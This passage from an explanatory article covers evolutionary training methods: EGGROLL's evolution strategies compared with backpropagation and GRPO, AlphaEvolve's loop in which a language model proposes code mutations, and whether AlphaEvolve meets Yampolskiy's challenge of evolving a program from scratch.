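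A single copy can therefore test only a simple pattern of changes to the weights, but averaging over many copies can produce much more complex changes. EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion weights and large populations. According to a formula in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), the shortcut increases the noise in the estimate for this table by only about 0.1%.

Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch by evolution, using populations of up to 1,048,576 on a single GPU. The largest population reached an error of 3.40 bits per character, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation on batches of text of the same size, but the evolutionary run used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The two networks had different designs, and the transformer used plain stochastic gradient descent instead of a more modern optimiser.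 The experiment shows that evolution can pretrain a language model, but at equal compute backpropagation would almost certainly have reached a lower error.

EGGROLL did better when it started from pretrained models. With the same GPU and running time, it solved 35% of Countdown puzzles with a model of 1.5 billion weights, compared with 23% for GRPO. This is a fairer comparison, although Sarkar and colleagues had chosen a kind of model that leaves more memory free for a large population. With transformers, the more common kind, EGGROLL and GRPO performed about equally. EGGROLL also raised the score of a model of 14 billion weights from 13% to 30% on problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, but there is no GRPO result to compare this with because GRPO needed too much memory to run on that model.

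Mathematically, an evolution strategy's update comes to match the gradient when the network has very many weights and the noise is small enough, so at this scale the strategy is a noisy form of gradient descent. Its success shows that a large amount of computing power can replace backpropagation. It is less informative about mutation and selection in nature, which don't average the changes of a million individuals into one parent.

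### How AlphaEvolve changes programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, changes programs instead of weights and has a language model write the mutations. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A person supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator, which is another program that scores the candidates.
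2. AlphaEvolve picks programs from its database and puts them into a prompt for a language model.
3. The language model proposes a change to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve compiles and runs the changed program, and the evaluator scores it.
5. If the program is correct and ranks high enough, it goes into the database and can become a parent. Otherwise AlphaEvolve discards it.
6. The cycle repeats. To keep the population varied, AlphaEvolve can maintain several separate groups, or keep the best program of each length and complexity.

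Suppose the task is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The initial program might place equal circles on a grid. The language model could suggest staggering the rows, and the evaluator would check that no circles overlap and then add up the radii. If the total rises, a later prompt can include the new program, and the model might then suggest adjusting every radius separately. A random change to a few characters of the program would almost never produce either idea.

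Novikov and colleagues reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the system found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous general method, from 1969, needed 49. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists practical uses, including scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up code. People could check these results by running the programs or proving them correct, which makes them more convincing than most claims about evolved software.

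### How much came from better mutations

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman et al., 2022) isolated the effect of the mutations by comparing random ones with changes proposed by a language model, using a short program that contained between one and five bugs. With more bugs, the random mutations quickly became useless, while the language model's success rate fell much more slowly. Random mutation has to fix every bug by chance, whereas a model trained on human corrections can recognise several at once.

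Better language models also reduced the number of attempts needed. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, used millions of proposals from a language model, while Novikov and colleagues say thousands are enough for AlphaEvolve. The two systems differ in other ways, but a thousandfold reduction is hard to explain without better proposals.

Selection also contributed. When Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same initial program every time, so that it couldn't build on its earlier successes, the results were worse on the two problems they tested. That test is the closest they came to comparing the same language model with and without evolution at similar compute. Results on both problems were also worse when they used only a small language model.

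Comparisons between these systems are less reliable. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source successor that beat two others, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine, but without matching the compute. None of these budgets includes training the language models, which probably took far more computation than the search.

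### Does AlphaEvolve meet Yampolskiy's challenge?

Yampolskiy asked for a program that would take an average programmer at least an hour to write and that had evolved from scratch without human help. AlphaEvolve easily meets the first condition, since it found a method for multiplying matrices that mathematicians had failed to find for over fifty years.

It doesn't clearly start from scratch. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes the initial program as typically naive, so that program may contribute little to the final result, but the language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human code. Yampolskiy allowed existing libraries, but counting a language model as a very large library would make the challenge almost meaningless, because a current model can often write a program that would take a person an hour in a single attempt, without evolution.

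People also help AlphaEvolve throughout. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator, which acts as the fitness function. That alone shouldn't disqualify the system, since Yampolskiy's challenge would be impossible without a fitness function. But the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* did part of the search themselves, because they spent many months revising their goals and constraints after seeing what AlphaEvolve produced.

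AlphaEvolve therefore doesn't meet the challenge. A fair test would start with random code and random mutations, and use an evaluator that nobody adjusts during the run. It could instead use a language model that had never seen human code, but then evolution or some other process would first have to discover what programmers already know.
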